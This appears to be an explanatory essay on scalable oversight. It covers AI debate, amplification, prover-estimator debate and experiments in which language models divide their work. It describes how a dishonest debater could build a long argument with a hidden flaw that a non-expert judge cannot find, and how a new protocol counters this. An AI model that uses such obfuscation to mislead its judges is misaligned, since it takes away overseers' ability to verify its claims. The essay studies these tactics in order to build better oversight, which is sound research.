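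Bob could trace Alice's lie about the primes below 100 by counting the primes in each half of the range, but he couldn't trace a similar lie about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. Suppose Alice claims that this number has no prime factors, then picks a dividing point and says that there are none below it and none above it. Fast tests prove that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows she is wrong, but he can't tell which half contains the error without information about the factors that nobody can work out.

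Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. They saw no comparable clue in the physics debates. A dishonest debater there could repeatedly choose a plausible subclaim that was about 50% likely to be true even if the final answer was wrong, and build on it. The resulting tree contained a mistake, but nobody could find it without checking every step.

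The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones may be equally long. For two of the physics problems, honest arguments had already reached about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. To reach the right verdict, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. A dishonest Bob can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge then sees almost the same thing, a complicated argument in which every step she checks looks right. If the debaters wrote out everything, a model trained to imitate a careful person could check each line, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

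Amplification has the same weakness. A worker may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. According to Barnes, people can't always distinguish the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one unless they expand the whole tree. In that case, the mistake is in how the worker split the question, even if people understand every piece.

Bob may also be suspicious for good reasons that he can't put into an argument. After solving many physics problems, he may feel that Alice's approach makes things messy and that another would be cleaner. Barnes thinks debate probably works badly for this kind of knowledge, which people acquire by noticing patterns rather than reasoning in steps.

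These findings come from people, but they are informal. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and Barnes said she would be excited to see somebody do it.

### Betting on the pieces

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing each debater's task. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, alone and in combination, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She earns points in proportion to his error, but only if she is right about its direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

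Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true, but that they are certainly not all true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is wrong by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick again, his next error is at most about 0.01. Alice gains very little because she can't point to a probability that is badly wrong. Bob therefore wins if neither debater can locate the flaw, whereas under the old rules he lost if he couldn't locate it himself.

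The new rules make an honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can express a little doubt about each of her subclaims. Her argument therefore has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't change the conclusion much. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

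Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. Somebody would have to overturn ten of the 40 to remove the majority. If they chose the ten at random, each of the 40 would have a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned. That probability is just enough to make the conclusion fail for certain, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion instead needs every one of 50 subclaims to be true, a 2% doubt about each may be enough to make it fail, and *ρ* is 50.

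Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question that comes up in it, she can win against any Bob. They also prove that against any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can hold her winnings down on average, using not much more computing power than she does. This second guarantee doesn't depend on stability. If Alice's argument is sound but delicate, the method errs on the side of safety and rejects it. She needs only one stable argument for her claim, however, even if there are many unstable ones. (The theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error in the definition of stability, which a version of July 2026 corrects.)

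The guarantee becomes weak when every step is essential. Repeatedly splitting a proof of a million steps in half takes twenty rounds. Each split has a *ρ* of 2, because the claim fails if either half does. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice shrinks by that factor in every round, to about one part in two million. Bob would need estimates even more precise than that to keep a liar from earning as much, and the theorem's bound on his computing power grows with the square of the precision. The bound also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split. One factor in it is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten.

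Prover–estimator debate therefore helps most with conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this suits questions of human judgement, where people should distrust any argument that depends precisely on many vague claims. An argument for the dam that drew on a dozen separate surveys could pass, but one that needed a dozen uncertain assumptions to all be true would probably fail, even if they all were.

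No people took part in this work, so it can't show whether judges would find the final questions manageable. Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some signs in these experiments that debate makes judges more accurate on standard sets of questions.

### When models divide the work

Language models are much cheaper to test than people. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets and compared its accuracy when it worked in separate steps and when it had to answer at once.

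| Levels of nesting | In steps | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Dividing the work made the model several times more accurate at every level, but it still failed on most of the problems with two or three levels. The brackets show how to split such a problem, so the difficulty was in doing each small piece reliably. MAKER, which added voting to a fixed procedure, later overcame that difficulty for the Towers of Hanoi.

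Newer systems let the model decide how to divide the work. In 2025, the computer scientists Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed recursive language models, which keep a long text in storage outside the model. The model writes short programs to search the text and cut it up, and can pass pieces to further language model calls. It is in much the same position as a worker with a pointer. On several tests with very long texts, the model did better this way than when it read the text directly. On some tests, much of the gain remained when the model could write programs but not make further calls, so storing the text outside the model sometimes mattered more than dividing up the reasoning.

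These results bear on people only indirectly, because a model that divides its own work can choose pieces that suit it, whether or not a person would find them natural. The model does leave a record of programs and subquestions that an overseer could read, much as Wu and colleagues' raters could trace a fact back to the page. But the tests scored only final answers, so they don't show whether someone reading that record would have noticed when the model divided a question badly.
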